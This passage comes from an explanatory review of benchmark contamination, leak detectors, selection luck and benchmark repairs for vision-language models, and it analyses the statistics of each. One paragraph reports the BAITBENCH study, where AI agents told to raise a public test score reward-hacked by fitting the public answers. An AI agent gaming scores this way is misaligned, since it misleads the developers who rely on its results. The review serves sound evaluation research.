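Song and colleagues label a multiple-choice drop of 0.2 to 1.6 points as minor leakage, 1.6 to 2.9 as partial and 2.9 or more as severe. The last threshold equals the average drop of the three copies that trained on the test questions. To judge whether such a drop could be noise, let a be the share of answers that change from right to wrong and b the share that change from wrong to right. Because the same questions appear before and after shuffling, the standard error on n questions is

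SE(Δ) = sqrt((a + b − Δ²)/n)

Song and colleagues tested 12 released models on multiple-choice questions before and after shuffling the answer options. For each model, they report the share of questions answered correctly only before the shuffle. Adding the change in accuracy to this share gives the share answered correctly only after the shuffle. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,340 ScienceQA test questions, the two shares were 10.5% and 11.8%. The standard error of the change in accuracy is 1.3 points, so a drop must exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from noise. On 1,000 MMStar questions, the standard error is 1.6 points and the threshold is about 3.1.

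For a model that changes its answers this often, a "severe" drop of 2.9 points would slightly exceed the noise on ScienceQA but not on MMStar. A "minor" drop would always be within the noise. If the contaminated copies changed their answers about as often, the 2.1-point drop after the middle leak was also within the noise, even though that copy had trained on every question in the sample.

Only one of the 36 multiple-choice results for released models reached the severe level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training split, with a standard error of 1.1, which is unlikely to be chance. On the test split, it fell by 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.3, which could be chance.

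When shuffling the answer options lowers a score by more than chance would explain, the cause may not be a leak. Yi-VL-6B's score on MMStar rose by 5.2 points after shuffling, more than three standard errors, and memorising the original order cannot explain a rise. The model may be biased towards certain option positions, and shuffling may have moved more right answers into them. The same bias could lower another model's score on another benchmark.

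Retranslation has a similar problem. The two largest drops among the 36 caption results were 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both were on Vintage, a dataset of artwork captions that Song and colleagues included because it was recent and less likely to have leaked. MM-Detect chooses the hidden word at random in each version of a caption, so one hidden word may be harder to guess than the other.

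Shuffling the answer options can also fail to reveal that a model has trained on a benchmark. InternVL2-8B, which had ScienceQA in its instruction data, scored 94.1% on a sample from the training split and 93.9% after shuffling. A model that has learned an answer well enough can pick it in any position, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate contamination in such cases.

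### Changing the image and the right answer

Park and colleagues make a more drastic change, which they call semantic perturbation. In one of their examples, the original photograph shows a speed-limit sign and the right answer is 35. The altered picture shows a similar road with a sign that reads 45, so a model that repeats the memorised answer is wrong. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick one of the wrong options at random and make it the new right answer.
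2. Have GPT-4o describe a picture that would fit the question and the new answer.
3. Generate that picture with Flux, an image generator, and ControlNet, an add-on that makes it follow the outlines of the original.
4. Discard the picture if the question no longer has one clear answer.
5. Score the model on the original and altered items, and flag it if it does worse on the altered ones.

The last step works only if the altered items are no harder than the originals. To check this, Park and colleagues tested models with no known training on the benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.0% on the original MMStar items and 78.2% on the altered ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose more, from 37.8% to 69.3%. The altered items were easier, partly because the generated pictures often make the relevant detail larger or clearer.

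After three epochs of training on the test, a copy of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 99.0% on the original items and 56.0% on the altered ones. It is unclear which copy these scores belong to, because Park and colleagues also report them for a copy trained on a mixture of six benchmarks, and report 97.2% and 49.1% for one trained on MMStar alone. Either way, the score drops by more than 40 points, about 20 times the standard error of a typical score on this many items.

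This drop is good evidence of a leak but a poor measure of its size. The leak raised the original score by 37.0 points, from 62.0% to 99.0%, while the excess drop, calculated as in the chart experiment, is 43.0 − (62.0 − 78.2) = 59.2 points. One reason for the difference is that memorised answers are now wrong rather than just unhelpful, as in VQA-CP. The repeated training may also have damaged the model's general ability, particularly because Park and colleagues chose learning rates that would inflate the score.

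The effect also occurs with real photographs. NaturalBench pairs photographs for which the same question has different answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 66% on both halves of the data. A copy trained on one half for three epochs scored 98.6% on that half and 53.1% on the other.

The signal was much weaker when models had to describe a picture in their own words. After one epoch of training on the test, copies trained with three of the four methods scored slightly higher on the altered pictures, so the rule did not flag them. Even after three epochs, the drops were only 2.5 to 4.4 points.

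### Which detectors failed

Park and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones, including two that alter the answer options. Option rotation (circular evaluation) reorders the options and requires the model to answer correctly in every order. Choice confusion makes the item easier by replacing the wrong options with right answers from unrelated questions. The team trained the models either by adjusting the original weights or with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The table below calls the first approach full training, although it sometimes covered only part of the model.

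| Model | Original MMStar items | New image and answer | Options rotated | Unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | 56.0% | 94.3% |
| Three epochs, LoRA | 96.0% | 63.6% | 55.8% | 93.1% |
| Three epochs, full training | 99.0% | 56.0% | 92.7% | 97.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | 26.1% | 71.9% |
| Three epochs, LoRA | 54.3% | 38.2% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
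| Three epochs, full training | 50.7% | 37.0% | 22.0% | 62.8% |

Rotating the answer options failed to expose the fully trained copy of Qwen2-VL. That copy had memorised nearly the whole test, yet it lost only 6.3 points under rotation, almost the same as the clean model's 6.1. Rotation did expose the LoRA copy, which lost 40.2 points. For LLaVA, rotation exposed the fully trained copy but not the LoRA copy, whose score rose slightly. That rise should be impossible if the original order counts as one of the rotations, so this result may contain an error.

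Choice confusion did not flag either contaminated LLaVA copy, since both scored higher on the easier items. But they gained only 12 to 15 points, while the clean model gained 34, so comparing them with the clean model would have revealed the leak. Park and colleagues still count this as a failure because outsiders seldom have a clean copy. Their own method does not need a clean copy of each suspect model, but they did need clean models to establish that the altered items were no harder.

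Three older methods for text models check whether a model has memorized the wording or order of the questions, but none separated clean from contaminated models. One hides the answer options and checks whether the model can reproduce them. Clean LLaVA did so 14.5% of the time, but the rate fell to 2.9% after three epochs of LoRA training on the leaked items.

Song and colleagues present shuffling the answer options as an effective way to detect leaked items, but Park and colleagues mark it as failing all three of their requirements for a detector: that it work without a clean model, work across training methods, and give a stronger signal after more exposure. Park and colleagues give scores only for the stricter rotation test, not for shuffling itself.

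Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. In Song and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of the early leak's advantage remained after shuffling. In Park and colleagues' experiment, one copy kept almost all of its advantage after rotation and another kept none. How much a model depends on option order evidently varies with how it learned the test. A large drop after shuffling is therefore a reason to investigate, but a stable score is not evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test items.

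### Small, early and reworded leaks

Semantic perturbation performed best in the comparison, but the leaks were easy to find. The models had trained on little besides the test, usually several times, just before the researchers examined them. In a real leak, a model may train on a question only once and then on a great deal of other data.

Park and colleagues came closest to this by mixing RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, into LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples and training for one epoch. The contaminated model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones. The researchers count this as a successful detection, but the difference is only 8 of 440 questions. If one answer in five changed between the versions, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the drop could easily be noise. A clean model's score rose by 4.3 points on the altered items, which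 makes a real effect more plausible. But the clean model scored 52.0% on the original items, so the contaminated model had no inflated score to detect. Park and colleagues also describe this as simulated pretraining leakage, but instruction data is a small fraction of what a VLM learns from.

Training on six benchmarks at once also weakened the leak, because RealWorldQA made up only 6.7% of the data and MMStar 13.3%. The method still flagged every copy, with drops of 1.6 to 43 points, but a drop of 1.6 points on MMStar is well within sampling noise.

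Park and colleagues also tested leaks of reworded questions, with mixed results. They had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and trained on the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. After three epochs, LLaVA's score on the original MMStar items rose to 62.4%, higher than after training on the exact questions. Its score on the altered items was 58.0%, a drop of only 4.4 points, compared with 13.7 after training on the exact questions. Qwen2-VL's score still dropped by about 41 points. All these leaks used the original images, so the experiment does not show what happens when the image is also cropped or redrawn.

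Reworded and partial copies are a serious concern in text models too. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which approximate copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data of the same kind. It also says that reinforcement learning after pretraining can erase the probability patterns that many detectors rely on. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that these patterns may be much less informative at the scale of pretraining. Model size may also matter. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which presents a regularly refreshed benchmark, cites experiments in which leaks favoured larger models, and the VLMs with planted leaks had only 7 to 13 billion parameters.

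Semantic perturbation is also limited to questions where the picture determines the answer and an image generator can redraw the picture. Image generators struggled with text and complicated geometry, so after filtering, Park and colleagues kept only 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and about a third of MMStar's 1,500 (478 according to their main text, although their scores are for 495). Clean LLaVA scored 37.8% on the remaining MMStar items and 32.9% on the full set, so the remaining items were somewhat easier. Leaked questions about dense charts or equations are the most likely to go unchecked.

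### Testing released models

Park and colleagues also applied their method to four released models without planting a leak. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL-2.5-8B all scored higher on the altered RealWorldQA items than on the originals, by 0.7 to 16.2 points. This is evidence against heavy memorisation of RealWorldQA, but a few questions could have leaked without a visible effect on the average.

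The audit by Xu and colleagues shows why detectors need a control model that is unlikely to have seen the test. One of their four detectors looks for questions that are unusually easy for one model compared with others, and another looks for questions that are unusually easy for several models. On SLAKE, both gave strong signals for medical and general VLMs. They gave similar signals for BLIP-2, which has no documented training on medical questions, so Xu and colleagues concluded that neither detector is reliable alone.

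Another of their detectors tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset in its published order than in random orders, which could happen if it had trained on the questions in that order. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, all five VLMs they tested gave the published order a higher probability, and BLIP-2 did not. This is fairly good evidence of exposure, but the copy contains only a training split, so the result does not show that a held-out test leaked. On PathVQA, one VLM and BLIP-2 both gave the published order a higher probability, probably because the dataset groups questions about the same source image.

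Park and colleagues found this order test useless for detecting leaks they had planted. Clean Qwen2-VL appeared to favour MMStar's published order, while a copy of LLaVA trained on the test for three epochs did not. One possible reason is that developers often shuffle training examples, so the model would not learn the original order.

A negative result means little unless researchers name the method and state what it could examine. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" only with these details, and not as evidence of clean training data. For a VLM, researchers should also state whether the check covered the questions, the images or both.

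## Choosing models by their public scores

A model can overfit a benchmark even if no test question enters its training data, because its developers use its scores to make decisions. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, score them on public benchmarks and continue with the one that scores best. They often choose data mixtures, image resolutions and prompts in the same way, and then publish the version that scored highest. Each choice lets a little information about the test into the model.

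### The best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 900 questions. The standard error is 1.53 points, so some checkpoints will score 68% and others 72% by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 1.87 × 1.53 = 2.9 points too high. The developer would publish 72.9% for a model no better than a competitor's that was tested once and scored 70%.

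Real checkpoints tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this selection luck. One can split each checkpoint's error into a part that all of them share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it has no influence on which checkpoint wins. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then

expected luck = e(N) × SE × sqrt(1 − ρ)

where e(N) is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. With a correlation of 0.7, the 2.9 points shrink to 1.6.

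| Versions tried | 900 questions, independent errors | 900 questions, correlation 0.7 | 10,500 questions, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 points | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 2.9 points | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.8 points | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The gain from luck grows slowly as a developer tries more versions of a model, and a larger test reduces it far more than trying fewer versions does. A developer who tries 1,000 versions on a test of 10,500 questions gains less from luck than one who tries 5 versions on a test of 900.

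Checkpoints usually differ in quality too, so choosing by score is still useful. If their true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 1.53 points, and their errors were independent, the winner would score about 4 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead would come from luck rather than higher true accuracy.

"True accuracy" here means accuracy on an unlimited number of questions like those in the benchmark. A data mixture that teaches the answer format or the most common answers raises true accuracy, just as one that improves vision does. Choosing models by score therefore favours format skill and shortcuts as well as luck, as happened when researchers tuned their methods on the VQA-CP test set.

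### When each score guides the next attempt

Picking the best from a fixed list is the mildest case. Developers usually look at the scores and then decide what to try next, which can inflate the final score much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a leaderboard that keeps its yes/no answers hidden:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score better than 50%.
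3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 200 random submissions on 900 questions, the best single set would score about 55% and the majority vote about 60%, although both come from random guesses. For k submissions and n questions, the score inflation from choosing the best set grows roughly as sqrt(log k / n), while the inflation from the majority vote grows as sqrt(k/n).

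An honest workflow can have a similar effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier that scored over 63% on the held-out data. A VLM developer who tests many small datasets, keeps those that raise the MMMU score and trains the final model on all of them follows much the same procedure.

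### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a held-out set that developers can query only through an algorithm. Their main version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm measures its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two are close.
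3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The threshold also contains random noise, so a developer cannot work out its exact value. In the coin-flip experiment, with a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried real information about the label, and the analyst could still use them to build a good classifier.

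In theory, the number of models a developer can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, if few of them overfit. But the constants in the proof are large. To keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth, with a 5% risk of failure and the smallest possible budget, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment succeeded with less cautious ones.

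The training data of VLMs looks nothing like most benchmarks, so accuracy on that data is a poor first estimate. The proof also holds for any other estimate. A benchmark's makers could publish half of their questions, use the score on that half in step 2, and keep the other half private, scoring models on it only through the algorithm.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler and suits a public leaderboard:

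1. Score the new submission on the hidden answers.
2. Compare the result with the team's best published score.
3. If it is better by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

If a submission fails step 3, the team cannot tell whether it was slightly better than the old one or much worse. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the answers. The random-answer attack becomes much less effective because it needs a score for every submission.

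A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. It calculates the standard deviation s of the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the old best, and uses s/√n as the margin, where n is the number of questions. Suppose a test has 900 questions, and the new model is right where the old one was wrong, or the reverse, on 15% of them. The margin is then about 1.3 points, so the new model must answer at least 12 more questions correctly than the old one to change the leaderboard.

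With k submissions and n test examples, the error of the Ladder's published scores is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than sqrt(log k / n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between these bounds with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4. These guarantees weaken if one team uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

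Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. The replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but it doesn't show that the contest needed the Ladder, because the contest had shown little overfitting.

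Neither algorithm can protect a test whose answers are public, such as MMMU's validation set, since developers can score their own models as often as they like.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

Test-set reuse has done much less damage than the theory allows. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both. On ImageNet, most papers had developed and tested their models on the same validation images. If this tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, because they had benefited from the most tuning.

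The models with the highest scores on the original tests lost the least accuracy on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the early network cudaconvnet fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its lead grew from 9.9 points to 18. On average, each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost all of the original ImageNet accuracy by selecting the easiest of their candidate images, which supports their view that the new test was simply harder.

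Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the winner. A random split makes the two parts equally hard on average, so a public score higher than the private one points to overfitting or chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

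The public and private scores agreed closely in most of the contests. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest accuracy contests, they differed by only about 1 point. Gaps larger than chance would predict were more common among these top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. The contests with large gaps usually had a non-random split or a very small test set, in one case with only 90 public examples. Based on these results, Roelofs and colleagues doubt that adaptive overfitting is a significant danger in ordinary machine learning, and question whether limiting test reuse makes results more reliable.

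One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it if they ignore every result that is not clearly better than the previous best. Similar models also make similar mistakes, so 1,000 submissions provide far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky score.

### Why VLMs may be different

These results are good evidence that people seldom overfit a large test set just by choosing among models. VLM developers, however, can also change their training data in response to a score. In the ImageNet era, researchers competed mainly with new architectures and training methods on a shared training set, but a VLM developer who sees a low score on sheet music can buy, collect or generate thousands of questions about sheet music for the next version.

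The resulting gain may be narrow, but a Kaggle-style comparison of public and private scores would not show this, because both sets of questions come from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues measured only how much models had overfitted to the particular public examples, and deliberately excluded other forms of overfitting.

VLM benchmarks are also smaller than many of the tests in these studies. Three of the four largest accuracy contests on Kaggle had public test sets of 3,171, 59,657 and 530,455 examples, and the rebuilt ImageNet test had 10,000. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions and MM-Vet has 218, fewer than the public test set of one contest with an unusually large gap. A difference of 1 or 2 points between leading VLMs is no larger than the gain that luck can produce when choosing the best of 20 checkpoints on 900 questions.

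In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book of the same title, Hardt argues more broadly that the main scientific product of the older benchmarks was their rankings, which carried over to other datasets much better than the scores did. In one test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images as different from ImageNet as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

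That experiment ranked architectures after training them all on the same new data. A VLM leaderboard ranks finished models, each trained on its own undisclosed data, so the stable ranking of architectures is only weak evidence that leaderboard rankings are reliable. Hardt similarly argues that a worse language model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". He also warns that rankings become fragile when a leaderboard combines many tasks, since adding weak models to some popular multi-task leaderboards can change the order of the strongest models.

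### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders rarely learn how many versions a company tried before it published a score. Some of this information has come from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users send a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means users prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

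Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested several unnamed versions of their models at once and could choose to publish only the one they preferred. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. The researchers found another 16 on the separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. They could not see the private versions' final scores, so the counts do not show how much Meta gained.

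The researchers estimated the possible gain with a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently. A summary of the findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, objects that the result depends on how widely the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. It argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best version, so only the gain from luck is a bias.

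Arena estimates that picking the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions, each with 3,000 votes, raises the score by about 11 points through luck alone. This is plausible, since the formula for the checkpoints gives about 14 points if the models in each vote are evenly matched.

Luck matters more when a model has fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a VLM from Cohere. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replies that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either side, overlap. They do, but a company that can publish the better of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that probably combines luck with a real difference. These models can process images, but their scores probably reflect mostly text conversations,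 because the researchers include the copies in their count for the main leaderboard.

Each side has an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers say only a few companies knew about private testing, while Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and any company may test several versions. By Arena's count, which includes vision models, Cohere tested nine models before release in early 2025.

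Arena's best defence against lucky scores is to keep collecting votes. If 3,000 new votes join 3,000 old ones, about half of the boost from luck disappears, and more votes remove most of the rest. If a company tested more than 10 versions of a model in parallel, Arena also plans to label the model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. A fixed benchmark can't correct scores this way, because rerunning a model on the same 900 questions largely reproduces its lucky score.

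However, fresh votes do not remove gains specific to the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data, then tested it on ArenaHard, which uses prompts in the style of the leaderboard. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not translate directly into leaderboard points. It still weakens Arena's claim that any sizeable rise must come from a substantially better model.

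### Automated tuning

AI agents can now train, score and select models themselves, which makes it easy to try many versions. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents modelling tasks with tables of numbers and told them to raise a public test score. In one task the labels were coin flips, so any lasting score above 50% had to come from fitting the public answers. Two language-model judges classified 16.3% of the results on this task as reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not generalise.

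In those cases, accuracy was typically 25 points higher on the public test than on a hidden one, compared with 0.5 points in the other cases. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this contrast partly reflects how they judged the cases. The agents could also read the public answers, although they were told to use them only through the scoring program. The experiment therefore points to a risk of automated tuning in general, but it doesn't estimate how much such tuning inflates VLM scores.

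### The missing measurement for VLMs

No one appears to have directly measured how much repeated selection has inflated VLM scores. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* argues that, on flawed benchmarks, gains of a few percent more plausibly come from overfitting to the benchmark's quirks than from real improvement. It cites earlier work for this claim but does not measure the effect of selection. The worked example makes the claim credible for small tests, but the size of the effect depends on how many versions developers try and how similar the versions' errors are. Developers seldom publish either.

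A developer could measure selection luck with little extra work by randomly splitting a benchmark in half, choosing the best version on one half and scoring that version once on the other. The average difference between the two scores, over many random splits, would estimate the selection luck on a test of half the size. One split would not be enough, because with 450 questions in each half, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points. The developer would need to save every version's answers and choose again for each split, since choosing a version on the whole benchmark would inflate its scores on both halves equally, on average.

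## Repairing a benchmark that can be gamed

Choosing models by their public scores favours those that exploit a benchmark's shortcuts, so one safeguard is to remove the shortcuts. Benchmark makers have deleted questions that models can answer without the image, added answer options, put the question text inside the image and required models to answer supporting questions correctly too. All of these repairs lower scores, but many would also lower the score of a model that used the image every time, so a lower score does not prove that the old one was inflated.

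### From MMMU to MMMU-Pro

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, revised MMMU in three steps:

1. They deleted questions that models could answer from the text. Four open language models answered every question ten times without the images. If at least three of them were right more than five times, the question was dropped. The researchers then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 for each subject.
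2. They raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o proposed new wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that had little to do with their images, which left 1,730.
3. They put the question inside the image. Annotators displayed each question on a screen with varying fonts and backgrounds, then took a screenshot or photograph. The model receives only this picture.

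A model's MMMU-Pro score is the average of its scores on the ten-option text version and the screenshot version. In 2024, these averages were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than the same models' scores on MMMU's validation questions.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the MMMU validation set, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. Its MMMU-Pro score, the average of the last two results, was about 17 points below its MMMU score. The filtering accounts for 4.4 of those points, the extra options for 10.7 and the screenshots for about 2. The 4.4 points are the least certain, because the validation set and the filtered set are different samples of MMMU questions.

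The screenshots lowered some models' scores much more than others'. VILA-1.5-40B, which had the largest total drop, scored 35.9% on the ten-option text version but 14.1% on the screenshots, where random guessing would score 12.4%. The model may have been unable to read the screenshots or to follow questions presented that way. Reading text in a picture is a visual skill, but not the college-level reasoning that MMMU is meant to test.

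The screenshots do not remove textual shortcuts either. A model that can transcribe the question can still exploit wording that gives away the answer, and most of the models Yue and colleagues tested could transcribe the questions well.

### How much of the drop is guessing

Extra options lower a score even if they remove no shortcut, because random guesses succeed less often. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. If c₄ and c₁₀ are the random-choice rates with four and ten options, and S₄ is the model's four-option score, then

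k = (S₄ − c₄) / (1 − c₄)

predicted ten-option score = c₁₀ + k(1 − c₁₀)

The random-choice rates are 24.9% and 12.8%. The second is above 10% because some questions have fewer than ten options. For GPT-4o, k is 39.8/75.1, or 53%, and the predicted score is 12.8 + 0.53 × 87.2 = 59.0%. The table shows the same calculation for four other models.

| Model | Four options | Ten options, predicted | Ten options, actual | Drop explained by guessing |
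|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% | 5.7 of 10.7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 57.9% | 55.0% | 5.8 of 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 48.1% | 39.9% | 7.2 of 15.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3% | 44.6% | 38.0% | 7.7 of 14.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 32.5% | 9.2 of 10.1 |

Guessing explains about half of GPT-4o's drop and nearly all of InternVL2-8B's. Much of the rest probably comes from elimination. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, and adding six plausible options reduces that advantage. GPT-4o mini may have relied on elimination more than GPT-4o did, since the gap between the two models grew from 9.4 points to 14.1, while the formula predicts only 10.9.

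Even the unexplained points do not measure shortcuts. A model may rule out options by looking at the picture, which is what the benchmark is meant to reward. Some of the new options may also be defensible answers, so a model that understood the question could be marked wrong.

The prompt can affect a model's score as much as the answer options do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% on the ten-option version when asked for a direct answer and 55.0% when asked to reason step by step. Yue and colleagues report the higher of the two scores for each model.

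### MMMU-Pro in 2026

Current frontier models have used up most of the headroom the repair created. *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a ranking by the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. On Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), an archived leaderboard dated 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.6%, and the top eight models are within 2.4 points of each other.

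The two rankings may use different versions of the test. LLM Reference's *mmmu pro*, a page that collects published scores, lists the Vals AI results as coming from the four-option version. At scores this high, having fewer options to guess from raises the score only slightly, since the formula converts 90.6% on four options to 89.1% on ten.

These scores are above the 85.4% that Yue and colleagues estimated for the best human experts. Yue's team based that estimate on the experts' answers from the original MMMU study and did not test anyone on the new version. Where an expert had not shown any working, they substituted a random choice among the new options.

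On MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap between two leading models means little. About two years after its release, the benchmark can no longer reliably rank the best models.

### Filtering eighteen benchmarks at once

MMGist is a larger repair. Yuan and colleagues built it from the 23,250 items in their audit of 18 benchmarks, using three filters:

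| Filter | An item goes if | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | five models without the image average over 50% on it (80% for yes/no items) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation | 12 models with the image average over 90% on it | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defects | human reviewers confirm a wrong gold answer, ambiguity or a scoring problem | 1,569 | 7,262 |

To find defects, the researchers first applied five simple rules, such as flagging items that all 12 models failed. The rules flagged 5,477 items. Five VLMs then judged each of these twice, with access to one another's verdicts the second time, and human experts reviewed every item that at least three of the five VLMs marked as defective.

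The average score of 27 models fell from 62.0% on the full pool to 41.7% on MMGist. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that shortcuts and saturated items had inflated the scores. But the saturation filter removes questions because models answer them correctly, so it would lower scores even if models had used the image to get every answer right.

Suppose an old model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 650. If someone deletes 500 questions that both models got right, their scores fall from 60% and 65% to 20% and 30%. The gap doubles from 5 points to 10, but neither model has changed. The comparison is also no more conclusive, because the models' results still differ on exactly the same questions. The shorter test does need less compute, which matters when a single run of Qwen3.5-27B on all 18 benchmarks takes 775 hours of GPU time.

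The same effect accounts for much of MMGist's reported 78% improvement in telling models apart. That figure is the rise in the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average. Since the average fell by a third, the coefficient would have risen by about 49% even if the spread had stayed the same. The spread grew by about 20%. For example, the gap between the top five and bottom five models widened from 26.9 points to 32.3.

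### Lower scores in nearly the same order

The filters barely changed the ranking. The rank correlation between the full pool and MMGist is 0.98, 21 of the 27 models moved by at most one place, and the top three stayed in order. Scores can therefore be inflated even when the ranking is sound. If every model can exploit the same giveaway wording, all their scores rise and their order stays much the same.

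Some close competitors changed places, though. GPT-5 led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the full pool, 70.0% to 69.6%, but trailed it on MMGist, 49.8% to 54.1%, and fell from fifth place to eighth. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places. Someone choosing between GPT-5 and Qwen3.6 would care more about their reversal than about the overall correlation.

The two rankings also share data, since MMGist's items make up 31% of the full pool. Every item comes from a public benchmark, so a model that had memorised MMMU could keep its advantage on the MMMU questions that remained after filtering. The high correlation is good evidence that shortcuts available to all models did little to distort the ranking, but it is not evidence that no model was fitted to these benchmarks.

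### Pruning predictable questions

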